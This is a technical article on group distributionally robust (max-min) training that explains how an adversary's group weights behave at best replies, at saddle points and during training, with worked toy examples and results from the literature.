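# Constraints on adversarial group weights in distributionally robust max-min training

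## What does an adversary choose in max-min training over groups?

Max-min training fits a machine-learning model to perform as well as possible on the group of data where it performs worst. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the data, which can be low even when the model performs badly on a small group. In max-min training, an adversary weights the groups to maximize the model's loss, and the learner looks for the model that minimizes this maximum. The adversary is a maximization inside the training objective, not an attacker. The designer chooses how freely the adversary can set the weights, and this choice affects the model's performance on both the worst-off group and the others.

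The Waterbirds dataset illustrates the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* from bird photographs, so that waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds mostly against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the paper, an image classifier trained in the usual way reached 97.3% accuracy on test photographs overall but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified nearly every training photograph correctly in all four combinations, so the weakness appeared only on new photographs.

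Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern representation disparity. Their opening example is speech recognition, where overall accuracy can be high while error on minority accents is also high. More data does not necessarily fix the problem. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, report that a language model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. When the training text was 10% reviews and 90% newswire, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

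### Groups, weights and the objective

Suppose the data fall into $m$ groups. A group may be a kind of photograph, a population of users or, in some applications, one of several rewards. The average loss of a model $\theta$ on group $g$ is $L_g(\theta)$. Group weights are nonnegative numbers $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that sum to one, and the set of all such weights is the weight simplex $\Delta_m$. The simplex is a line segment for two groups and a triangle for three. At each corner, or vertex, one group has all the weight.

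Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the textbook name for ordinary training, keeps the weights fixed at the groups' shares of the training data, $p_1,\dots,p_m$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{g} p_g L_g(\theta).$$

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) lets the weights vary over the whole simplex and takes the worst case:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q\in\Delta_m} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

Because the sum is linear in the weights, the inner maximum is simply the largest group loss.

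In a toy problem that illustrates these formulas, the model has one parameter $\theta$. Group A, with 90% of the data, has loss $\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$. Group B, with the remaining 10%, has loss $(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=1$. ERM gives $\theta=0.1$, where the average loss is 0.09, A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.81. Group DRO gives $\theta=0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.25, because a lower $\theta$ would raise B's loss and a higher one would raise A's. Compared with ERM, group DRO reduces the worst group loss from 0.81 to 0.25 but raises the average loss over the data from 0.09 to 0.25.

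All of this is a min-max problem, because losses are bad. With rewards the same problem becomes max-min. Define each group's reward as $r_g(\theta)=c-L_g(\theta)$ for some constant $c$. The weights sum to one, so the constant passes straight through:

$$\max_\theta\min_q\sum_g q_g r_g(\theta)=c-\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The same models solve both sides, and the same weights are worst for them. The constant must be the same for all groups, because giving each group its own constant would change which group counts as the worst.

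The adversary chooses its weights from an allowed set $Q\subseteq\Delta_m$, often called the "uncertainty set" or "ambiguity set" in the literature. Max-min training is ERM when $Q$ contains only the data shares and group DRO when $Q$ is the full simplex. Sets between these extremes give the adversary partial freedom. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) describes the same spectrum for decision problems in general, where the choice of set can represent anything from a planner who knows the probabilities exactly to one who knows only which outcomes are possible.

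### Three things that go by the name of the adversary's weights

A statement such as "the adversary puts all the weight on one group" can be true or false of the same problem, depending on which weights it refers to.

In the simplest sense, the adversary chooses its best reply to a fixed model. At the ERM solution of the toy problem, $\theta=0.1$, group B has the larger loss, so the best reply over the full simplex gives B a weight of one and A a weight of zero. The best reply depends on the model. At $\theta=0.5$, the two losses are equal, so every choice of weights is a best reply.

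The weights at the saddle point are something else. Write $F(\theta,q)=\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$ for the weighted loss. A saddle point is a model $\theta^*$ with weights $q^*$ from the allowed set such that neither player gains by moving alone:

$$F(\theta^*,q)\le F(\theta^*,q^*)\le F(\theta,q^*)\quad\text{for every allowed } q \text{ and every } \theta.$$

In the toy problem, $q^*$ gives each group a weight of one half, because $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ has its minimum at $\theta=0.5$. This is an interior mixture (both weights are strictly positive), whereas the best reply to the ERM model was a vertex. Retraining with the best-reply weights instead of $q^*$ would give $\theta=1$, where group A's loss is 1, higher than group B's loss under ERM.

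In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) describe the saddle point as the equilibrium of a game between the learner and nature, with $q^*$ as the hardest mixture. They say, loosely, that the objective rises if either player moves away from equilibrium, but by the left-hand inequality, a change in the weights can only lower the objective or leave it unchanged.

A saddle point may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, and the model family and the allowed set are convex and compact, the max-min model also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed weighting. They then give a non-convex counterexample with two data points, in which the max-min model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimizing the weighted loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0 for any choice of weights. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so referring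 to "the" saddle-point weights is often an idealization for them.

Finally, an algorithm produces a sequence of weights during training. If the adversary in the toy problem makes a best reply at every step, it first puts the weight on B, which pushes $\theta$ above 0.5. It then switches the weight to A, which pushes $\theta$ back down, and the weights keep alternating. They never equal the saddle-point weights of one half each at any step, though their running average approaches those values if the steps are small. The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts weight gradually toward groups with high current loss, so its weights follow a smoother path, but the weights at a given step are still only one point on that path.

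For this reason Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, have their algorithms return the average of the models and the average of the weights over all rounds. They judge the resulting pair $(\bar\theta,\bar q)$ by the gap

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}F(\bar\theta,q)-\min_\theta F(\theta,\bar q),$$

which is zero exactly at a saddle point. For the toy problem's ERM model paired with the data shares, the gap is $0.81-0.09=0.72$. It is also an upper limit on how far the model's worst group loss exceeds the best attainable one, here $0.81-0.25=0.56$. Their convergence guarantee, which assumes convex losses, covers the averaged pair. A training log in which one group holds nearly all the weight at some step is therefore weak evidence about the solution.

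### A forecast or a rule of fairness

Why train against the worst weights at all? There are two common answers, and they do not support the same constraints.

In one interpretation, the adversary protects against an unknown change in group proportions between training and deployment. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) states the assumption behind this interpretation: the distribution of data within each group stays the same, and only the frequencies of the groups change. Each set of weights then describes a possible future population, and the model's expected loss cannot exceed the max-min value under any mix in the allowed set.

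Mohri and colleagues arrive at this reading from federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Whether a phone takes part in training may depend on whether it is charging or online, so the groups' shares of the data partly reflect how the data happened to be collected and poorly predict who will use the model. They also show that if the real population's mix of groups lies outside the allowed set, their bound on its loss loosens in proportion to its distance from the nearest allowed mix.

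The other answer is moral. Hashimoto and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as a resource to distribute and appeal to John Rawls's difference principle, which favors the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. Mohri and colleagues propose a similar rule called "good-intent fairness", where the learner minimizes the largest loss on any protected group. They caution that if the salaries in a data set already reflect discrimination against women, a model that predicts those salaries equally well for everyone reproduces the discrimination. Under the fairness interpretation, a weight of one on a small group means only that this group is currently the worst off, since the weights are not forecasts.

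The two answers can be hard to separate, because how a model treats a group may change the group's size. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier whose users leave at a rate equal to their error rate. Two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and retraining by ERM then favored the other. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

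They have different implications for limits on the weights. If weights are forecasts, the full simplex is hard to defend, because it includes populations that nobody expects to meet. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so their share would have to grow by a factor of about 86 for them to be the only birds. Guarding against such a future can increase the loss under more plausible mixes. Suppose that group B in the toy problem could grow from 10% of the population to at most 30%. The best choice is then $\theta=0.3$, with an expected loss of at most 0.21 under any plausible mix, while the group DRO solution has a loss of 0.25 under all of them.

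Oren and colleagues do not expect one language model to do well on every conceivable text, so their method, topic CVaR, lets the adversary choose only mixtures of topics that overlap sufficiently with the training distribution.

If the weights express fairness, they need not describe a plausible population. A group has a claim to decent accuracy whether or not it could ever make up the whole population. Limiting its weight therefore needs another justification, most likely one based on how much protecting that group harms the others.

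### From games against nature to groups of data

The mathematics behind max-min training is older than machine learning. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games in 1928, and in the 1940s Abraham Wald recast statistical decisions as games against nature, in which the statistician looks for the rule with the smallest maximum risk. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a max-min problem with an unknown probability distribution. A newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand must decide how much stock to order, and maximizes the expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra call Scarf arguably the first to take this approach.

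Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the later history in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Robust optimization, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973, dropped probabilities and guarded against every outcome in a set, which often made it too cautious. In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility of 1989 gave the worst-case criterion a foundation in the theory of choice. Sets of distributions defined by means and variances always include some that ample data would rule out, because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, Ben-Tal, den Hertog, De Waegenaere and colleagues (2013) instead used all probability vectors within a certain divergence of a reference vector, a set that arises naturally as a statistical confidence set.

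Machine learning researchers adopted these divergence sets and at first applied them to individual examples. In classification, an adversary free to reweight single examples puts more weight on whatever the model gets wrong. Hu and colleagues proved that, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%, the worst-case error rate then ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, so the learner still ends up with the classifier that suits the training distribution. They proposed making all examples within a user-specified group share the same weight. In 2019 Mohri and colleagues used the group form for federated learning, Oren and colleagues for topics in text, and Sagawa and colleagues for large neural networks. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still uses this set-up, modelling the population as a mixture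 of client distributions with unknown weights, which may differ from the clients' shares of the samples.

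## When does the adversary put all its weight on one group?

Against a fixed model, the adversary can always do as well as possible by putting all its weight on one group, but its weights at the saddle point may still be spread over several groups. Whether they are depends on how the other groups fare when a model is optimized for one group alone.

### The best reply to a fixed model

Fix a model $\theta$ and let $M$ be its largest group loss. Because the weights sum to one,

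$$M-\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)=\sum_g q_g\bigl(M-L_g(\theta)\bigr).$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the weighted loss never exceeds $M$. It reaches $M$ exactly when every group with positive weight has a loss of $M$. If one group has a strictly higher loss than all the others, the only best reply is the vertex for that group. If several groups tie for the highest loss, the best replies are their vertices and any mixture of them. The argument holds for losses of any shape and for any model, including neural networks.

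The adversary puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, however small the lead. If one group has a loss of 0.500, a second group with a loss of 0.501 gets all the weight, just as it would with a loss of 5. A small change in the model can therefore move the adversary's best reply from one vertex to another, which is one cause of oscillation during training.

A vertex is also a best reply when the payoff is convex in the weights. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, start from such a payoff. Their model has to imitate a mixture of data sources, and its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. They replace the divergence from the mixture with the weighted average of the divergences from the separate sources, which is linear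 in the weights. For every model, the two payoffs have the same maximum. But when distinct sources tie, mixing them under the original payoff gives the adversary strictly less than either source alone, so the adversary cannot mix them at a saddle point. The linear payoff makes such saddle points possible.

### Equal losses at the saddle point

At a saddle point $(\theta^*,q^*)$, the weights are a best reply to the model, so the argument above gives an equal-loss condition:

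$$q^*_g>0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_g(\theta^*)=\max_h L_h(\theta^*).$$

All groups with positive weight have the same loss, and no group has a higher one. The adversary can therefore give every group positive weight only if all the groups have equal losses.

When the losses are equal, all weights give the adversary the same payoff. The learner's side of the problem then determines $q^*$, because $\theta^*$ must be the best model for that mixture.

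Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give an example with a linear classifier and two populations that need different decision boundaries. ERM classified 97% of the majority correctly but only 58% of the minority. Group DRO changed these figures to 83% and 82%. The equal-loss condition applies to training loss rather than accuracy, but here the accuracies nearly matched too. The paper also reports that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two populations equally. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of the people, accuracy averaged over all people falls instead.

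### Two groups, one with a floor under its loss

A small change to the toy problem can produce both kinds of solution. Group A now has 80% of the training data and a loss of $\theta^2$. Group B has 20% of the data and a loss of $(\theta-1)^2+c$. The constant $c\ge 0$ is a floor on B's loss that no model can remove, perhaps because B's labels are noisy.

Suppose that B has weight $w$ and A has weight $1-w$. The weighted loss is

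$$(1-w)\theta^2+w(\theta-1)^2+wc.$$

Its derivative in $\theta$ is $2\theta-2w$, so the best model is $\theta=w$. Putting this back into the formula gives the lowest loss that the learner can attain against the weight $w$:

$$h(w)=w(1+c-w).$$

Both losses are convex in $\theta$, so the saddle-point weight is the one that maximizes $h$. The slope of $h$ is $1+c-2w$, which is B's loss minus A's loss at $\theta=w$. Increasing the weight on B therefore raises $h$ as long as B still has the higher loss after the learner adapts. The slope reaches zero at $w=(1+c)/2$, if this value is at most one.

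For $c=0.2$, the saddle point is $w=0.6$, where both groups have a loss of 0.36. For $c=1.5$, the formula gives 1.25, which is not a valid weight, so the adversary stops at $w=1$. The model is then $\theta=1$, with a loss of 1 on A and 1.5 on B.

| Floor $c$ | Method | Weight on B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ERM | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | Group DRO | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
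| 1.5 | ERM | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.14 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | Group DRO | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

The groups' shares of the data determine the ERM solution but have no effect on the group DRO solution. If B made up 1% of the data, the adversary would still give it a weight of 0.6 or 1.

With $c=1.5$, the losses are equal at $\theta=1.25$, where both are 1.5625. Both are lower at $\theta=1$, so requiring equal losses here would harm both groups. Max-min training does not aim for equal losses, though they occur at some saddle points.

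Switching from ERM to group DRO at $c=1.5$ removes all of B's avoidable loss (0.64) but raises A's loss from 0.04 to 1. This is the right trade by the worst-case criterion, because no model can bring B's loss below 1.5, and A's loss does not affect the worst case while it stays below that level.

### The test for a one-group solution

The example suggests a general test. Let $\theta_k$ be a model that minimizes the loss of group $k$ alone. Then $\theta_k$ and a weight of one on group $k$ form a saddle point exactly when

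$$L_k(\theta_k)\ge L_g(\theta_k)\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

For the adversary to put all its weight on group $k$, a model $\theta_k$ that is optimal for $k$ alone must still give $k$ the highest loss, possibly tied with other groups. This follows directly from the definition. With all the weight on $k$, the weighted loss is $L_k$, which $\theta_k$ minimizes. Putting all the weight on $k$ is a best reply to $\theta_k$ exactly when no other group has a higher loss under $\theta_k$.

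If the test succeeds, $\theta_k$ also solves the group DRO problem, even when the losses are not convex. For any other model $\theta$,

$$\max_gL_g(\theta)\ge L_k(\theta)\ge L_k(\theta_k)=\max_gL_g(\theta_k).$$

A designer can therefore apply the test before any max-min training by fitting a separate model to each group and measuring each model's loss on all the groups. With neural networks the result is approximate, because training may not find the true minimum.

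In the example, the best model for group B alone is $\theta=1$, where B's loss is $c$ and A's is 1, so B passes the test when $c\ge1$. Group A never passes, because at its own best model, $\theta=0$, A's loss is 0 and B's is $1+c$.

A group can be harder than the others without attracting all the weight. At $c=0.2$, B has the higher floor, but a model trained on B alone would leave A with a loss of 1, so the adversary would move weight back to A. Słowik and Bottou describe data from a deficient source, such as bad cameras, where the loss is systematically higher than elsewhere. They say plain group DRO then amounts to optimizing only for that source, with small gains there and a massive loss of performance for everyone else. By the test, this happens only if the source still has the highest loss after the model has specialized in it.

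The test also limits the harm to other groups, because in a one-group solution none of them can have a higher loss than group $k$, which holds all the weight. Below that limit, however, the objective does not depend on their losses. If several models are equally good for group $k$, max-min training does not favor the one that performs best on the others.

### Robust models and fixed mixtures

If the saddle-point weights were known in advance, could ordinary training on that mixture replace the adversary? For convex losses the answer is nearly yes. Sagawa and colleagues' result, that the max-min model then minimizes the loss under some fixed weighting, rests on a short argument. Let $\theta^*$ minimize the worst-case loss, and let $q^*$ maximize the lowest loss that the learner can attain. Then

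$$\min_\theta F(\theta,q^*)\le F(\theta^*,q^*)\le\max_qF(\theta^*,q).$$

The left end is the best value the adversary can guarantee by fixing its weights first, and the right end is the best value the learner can guarantee by fixing its model first. When the losses are continuous and convex and both sets are convex and compact, the two values are equal by a minimax theorem. The middle term then equals both, so $\theta^*$ minimizes the loss under $q^*$.

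By the theorem, $\theta^*$ is a minimizer, but it may not be the only one. For example, if two groups have losses $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the robust model is $\theta=0.5$ and the saddle-point weights are one half each. Under those weights, every model has a weighted loss of 0.5, so ordinary training might return $\theta=0$, which leaves one group with a loss of 1. Strict convexity, as in the example with groups A and B, rules this out.

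The theorem also does not identify the weights. At $c=0.2$, equal weights, a common guess, would give $\theta=0.5$ and a loss of 0.45 for B, compared with 0.36 at the saddle point. Sagawa and colleagues compared equal sampling of the groups with group DRO on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on the worst group was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with group DRO. The networks in that experiment have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not guarantee that any better fixed weights exist. Where they do exist, finding them takes about as much work as solving the robust problem.

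Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a weaker result that does not require convexity. Suppose that each group's loss is differentiable and that $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the largest group loss. Then some mixture of the groups has zero gradient at $\theta^*$:

$$\sum_gq_g\nabla L_g(\theta^*)=0.$$

The proof is geometric. Collect the groups' gradients at $\theta^*$ and form their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. If the hull contains the origin, the weights that produce the origin are the required mixture. Suppose instead that it does not, and let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to the origin. Moving from $u$ toward any other point $x$ of the hull cannot bring us closer to the origin, which implies that $\langle u,x-u\rangle\ge0$ and hence

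$$\langle u,x\rangle\ge\|u\|^2>0.$$

A hyperplane perpendicular to $u$ thus separates the hull from the origin, and every group's gradient has a positive inner product with $u$. A small step from $\theta^*$ in the direction $-u$ therefore lowers every group's loss. The largest loss falls too, which contradicts the assumption that $\theta^*$ was a local minimum.

The theorem as stated takes the hull over every group, so the mixture can give weight to groups that are not the worst. The same argument works with only the tied worst groups, since the other groups' losses stay below the maximum after a small enough step. The resulting weights also satisfy the equal-loss condition.

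Zero gradient does not imply a minimum, as a counterexample by Słowik and Bottou demonstrates. The losses of two groups are

$$L_1(\theta)=\tanh(1+\theta)+\varepsilon\theta^2,\qquad L_2(\theta)=\tanh(1-\theta)+\varepsilon\theta^2,$$

with a small positive $\varepsilon$. The function tanh climbs from $-1$ to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so moving $\theta$ in either direction helps one group and harms the other. The larger of the two losses has its minimum at $\theta=0$, where both are about 0.76. The slopes there are equal and opposite, so the half-and-half mixture has zero gradient. But both curves bend downward at that point, and so does any mixture of them. The robust solution is a local maximum of the mixture loss.

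With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the loss on an equal mixture of the two groups drops from 0.76 at $\theta=0$ to about 0.02 near $\theta=3.8$ or $\theta=-3.8$. At either point, one group has a loss of about 1.01 and the other about $-0.98$. Ordinary training on the equal mixture would therefore improve one group by making the other worse. No other weights would make $\theta=0$ a minimum either.

In non-convex problems, ordinary training on a fixed mixture may miss solutions where groups tie for the largest loss, but this cannot happen when a single group is strictly the worst. Near a solution with a single worst group, the largest loss is that group's loss, so a local minimum of the largest loss is also a local minimum of the group's loss.

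It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Słowik and Bottou suggest that very large networks often avoid the problem, because their loss surfaces during training are almost flat except in a few directions that curve upward. They acknowledge that this needs more evidence and a formal treatment.

If a large network fits all the training data almost perfectly, every group has a loss near zero. All the groups then tie, and almost any weights satisfy the saddle-point conditions. The fixed-mixture theorems still hold, but the choice of mixture no longer affects which models are optimal. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and group DRO with standard regularization both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, also with standard regularization, group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, so a tie in the training loss does not guarantee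 identical models.

### Searching over mixtures with MixMax

In the example with groups A and B, the saddle point came from maximizing $h(w)$, the lowest loss attainable for each mixture. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, extend this approach to flexible models. They use the fact that common losses are convex in a model's predictions even when they are not convex in its parameters. If the learner may choose any bounded prediction function, instead of a particular network's parameters, the problem becomes convex and a minimax theorem applies.

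The solution then has two stages. The adversary's stage finds the mixture with the highest attainable minimum loss:

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}H(q),\qquad H(q)=\min_f\sum_gq_gL_g(f).$$

The learner's stage fits a model to that mixture in the ordinary way. The function $H$ is concave, so any local maximum the search finds is also a global maximum. Thudi and Maddison prove concavity for squared error and for cross-entropy, which penalizes a classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. But concavity holds for any loss, because a minimum of functions linear in $q$ is always concave. For squared error and cross-entropy, there is also an explicit formula for the best predictor on a mixture, which makes the slope of $H$ easy to compute.

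When the groups have the same distribution of inputs, the best predictor for the mixture is the weighted average of the groups' own best predictors. When the inputs differ, each predictor counts more where its group's inputs are more common:

$$f_q(x)=\frac{\sum_gq_g\,p_g(x)\,f_g(x)}{\sum_gq_g\,p_g(x)},$$

where $p_g(x)$ is the density of inputs in group $g$. MixMax trains one model per group to estimate $f_g$ and, if necessary, estimates the input densities. It starts from equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight in the direction that raises the loss of the combined predictor. The final weights can serve to train a new model or to combine the models already trained.

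The guarantee requires finitely many groups and a loss that is bounded and convex in the predictions. Cross-entropy is bounded only if no label's probability comes too close to zero. The model must also be able to represent the best predictor for any mixture, and training must find it. That predictor must be unique, or fitting the right mixture might return the wrong minimizer.

When all the weight falls on one group, the minimizer of the mixture's loss may not be unique. If another group has inputs that never occur in the weighted group, the mixture contains no examples of those inputs, so predictions for them don't affect its loss. The theorem still guarantees that some minimizer is robust, but ordinary training on the mixture may not find it.

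In one synthetic example, two groups have the same inputs $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, but mirror-image label probabilities of $0.5+0.5\cos(\pi x)$ and $0.5-0.5\cos(\pi x)$. Equal weights make both labels equally likely for every input, so the robust classifier guesses at random. This classifier is fair to both groups but useless, so an interior solution, in which both groups get some weight, doesn't show that the model is good.

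Another example is a regression problem with three groups, whose targets are $0.5+0.2\cos(\pi x)$ and the constants 0.1 and 0.15. MixMax balanced the two extreme functions and gave no weight to the group at 0.15. This follows from the equal-loss condition, because halfway between the extremes, each extreme group has a mean squared error of 0.045, while the group at 0.15 has an error of 0.0275. The saddle point therefore lies on an edge of the triangle of weights, between two vertices.

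MixMax's gains over equal weights were uneven on real data. Thudi and Maddison trained XGBoost, a system of boosted decision trees, on twelve variants of census income data and CelebA's annotations. In nine variants, worst-group accuracy with MixMax was within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy with equal weights. The largest gain was from 53.8% to 57.0%, on a CelebA task with only five features. MixMax tended to help more where separate models for each group did much better than the model trained with equal weights. Its main practical limitation is that it requires estimates of input densities, which take a lot of data when the inputs have many dimensions.

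### A case where the weights stayed balanced

Cortes and colleagues report a recent case in which an unconstrained adversary did not concentrate its weight on one group. They combine several frozen language models, each trained on its own data source, through a small network called a gate. The gate takes a whole text as input and sets how much each model contributes to the text's probability. During the gate's training, the adversary chooses the mixture of sources and can use any weights on the simplex.

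Cortes and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with two sources and a vocabulary of 100 tokens. One source counts upward by one at each step and the other counts downward, and both wrap around at the end. The adversary's weights quickly settled near 0.5 each, without the oscillation often seen in adversarial training. They interpret this as an equilibrium in which the gate serves both sources about equally well, so the adversary gains nothing by concentrating its weight on one of them.

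The symmetry of the task probably accounts for much of this. Two consecutive tokens reveal which source a text comes from, but the gated model's probabilities must sum to one over all texts, so the gate still has to divide a total probability of one between the sources. Giving one source a larger share raises the loss on the other. Because the sources are mirror images, their models should be about equally good, and equal shares then give equal losses. Weights of one half each support that division.

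If one source's model were worse, the adversary would shift weight toward that source, but not all of it. The calculation is simplest for a gate that gives model $k$ the same share $s_k$ for every text. Cortes and colleagues show that, when the sources have no texts in common, the loss on source $k$ is $\varepsilon_k-\log s_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the loss of that source's own model. Against weights $q$, the best shares are $s_k=q_k$. Equal losses then require

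$$q_k=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_k}}{\sum_je^{\varepsilon_j}}.$$

For model losses of 0.1 and 1, the weights are about 0.29 and 0.71. No source can get all the weight, however poor its model, because a share of zero would make the loss on the other source infinite. The same limit applies to a gate that takes the text as input, since it has the same total probability to divide. Group A in the earlier example lacked this protection because its loss rose only to 1 even when the learner ignored it completely.

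The gated approach also worked on less symmetrical data. Cortes and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, computer code and educational web pages as sources, and report a test loss of 4.994 per token for the gated model and 5.133 for a single model of matching size trained on all three. This result supports the architecture but does not show how an unconstrained adversary divides its weight when some sources are inherently harder to predict.

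## What happens in training when the weights concentrate?

Max-min training should end at a saddle point. It approaches that point, if at all, through many small updates, each based on a few examples. When the weights concentrate along the way, the updates can overshoot, ignore some groups or depend on very little data.

### The group DRO algorithm

The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues starts from some positive weights and repeats four steps:

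1. Draw a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the model against the gradient of the example's loss, with a step size of $\eta_\theta q_g$.

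In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found that the earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, was unstable under some settings.

To see where the weights go, suppose that every step uses the exact losses of all the groups, with a single step size $\eta$. The new weights then solve

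$$q^{t+1}=\arg\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\Bigl\{\sum_gq_gL_g(\theta^t)-\frac1\eta\sum_gq_g\log\frac{q_g}{q_g^t}\Bigr\}.$$

The first sum favors groups with high losses. The second is the KL divergence from the previous weights, which keeps each step small. Applying the update $T$ times gives

$$q_g^T\propto q_g^0\exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_{t<T}L_g(\theta^t)\Bigr).$$

An exponential is never zero, so every group keeps a positive weight at every finite step. But the exponent contains the sum of all past losses, so if one group's loss stays above another's by a fixed amount, the ratio of their weights grows exponentially and the second group's weight tends to zero.

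In the running example with a floor of $c=1.5$ under group B's loss, the weights concentrate on B. B's loss exceeds A's by at least 0.5 for any model between $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$. With equal starting weights and $\eta=0.1$, A's weight is below 0.00005 after 200 steps.

The divergence term in group DRO limits how fast the weights move but not how far they eventually go. If the penalty were instead on the distance from fixed reference weights $p$, the solution would be proportional to $p_ge^{\eta L_g}$, which depends only on the current losses. Bounded losses would then keep every weight above a fixed positive level, however long training lasted.

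### Jumping over the saddle point

With $c=0.2$, the running example has its saddle point at $\theta=0.6$, with a weight of 0.6 on B. If the adversary and the learner take turns making full best responses, starting from the ERM model at $\theta=0.2$, they move away from this point. B has the higher loss at the start, so the adversary gives B all the weight, and the learner moves to $\theta=1$. There A's loss is 1 and B's is 0.2, so the adversary switches all the weight to A, and the learner moves to $\theta=0$. B's loss is then 1.2, so the adversary switches back to B.

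The model then alternates between 0 and 1 and never reaches 0.6. Its worst group loss alternates between 1.2 and 1, compared with 0.84 for ERM and 0.36 at the saddle point. Averaging alone gives the model $\theta=0.5$, where B's loss is 0.45, still above the loss at the saddle point.

Small steps by the learner correct the average. Suppose that the adversary still puts all its weight on the worse group, but the learner takes gradient steps of size $\eta$. Near $\theta=0.6$, a step on B raises $\theta$ by about $0.8\eta$, and a step on A lowers it by about $1.2\eta$. The model hovers around 0.6 only if these movements cancel. If $f$ is the fraction of steps on B, this requires

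$$0.8f=1.2(1-f),$$

so $f=0.6$, which is the saddle-point weight on B.

If the adversary also updates its weights gradually, they can converge. With exact losses, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.1 for both players, B's weight is within 0.001 of 0.6 after 100 steps. The curvature of the losses damps the oscillation because it makes the learner's best response change smoothly with the weights.

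Without curvature, gradual updates may not settle. In the simplest zero-sum games, each player mixes a few fixed moves and the payoff is linear in both mixtures. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) studies these games when both players use multiplicative weights, the kind of update in step 2. Play drifts toward the boundary, where some moves have almost no weight, even if the equilibrium gives every move a positive weight. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play concentrates around single moves when the updates include random noise.

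The drift comes from the finite step size. According to *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023), in the limit of infinitely small steps, play cycles around an interior equilibrium at a constant distance, measured by cross-entropy. It moves to the boundary only when no interior equilibrium exists. Weights can therefore concentrate during training because of the step size as well as because of the problem itself.

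### What the theory guarantees

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues bound the expected error of the average model after $T$ steps. The error is the amount by which its worst group loss exceeds the best attainable one, and the bound is

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups, and the three constants $B$ limit the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

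The factor $m$ in front comes from the noise of sampling one group per step and scaling up its loss to stand in for all $m$. Zhang and colleagues remove this factor by drawing one example from every group at each step. For a given accuracy, their bound on the total number of examples is lower by a factor of $m$.

Neither result covers the final model from training, which is usually the one people want to use. Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, obtain a guarantee for it by adding a small perturbation that gives the problem curvature for both players. Their error bound shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$ when the number of steps $T$ is known in advance, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. When $T$ is unknown, the bound shrinks as $T^{-1/5}$, and halving it takes 32 times as many.

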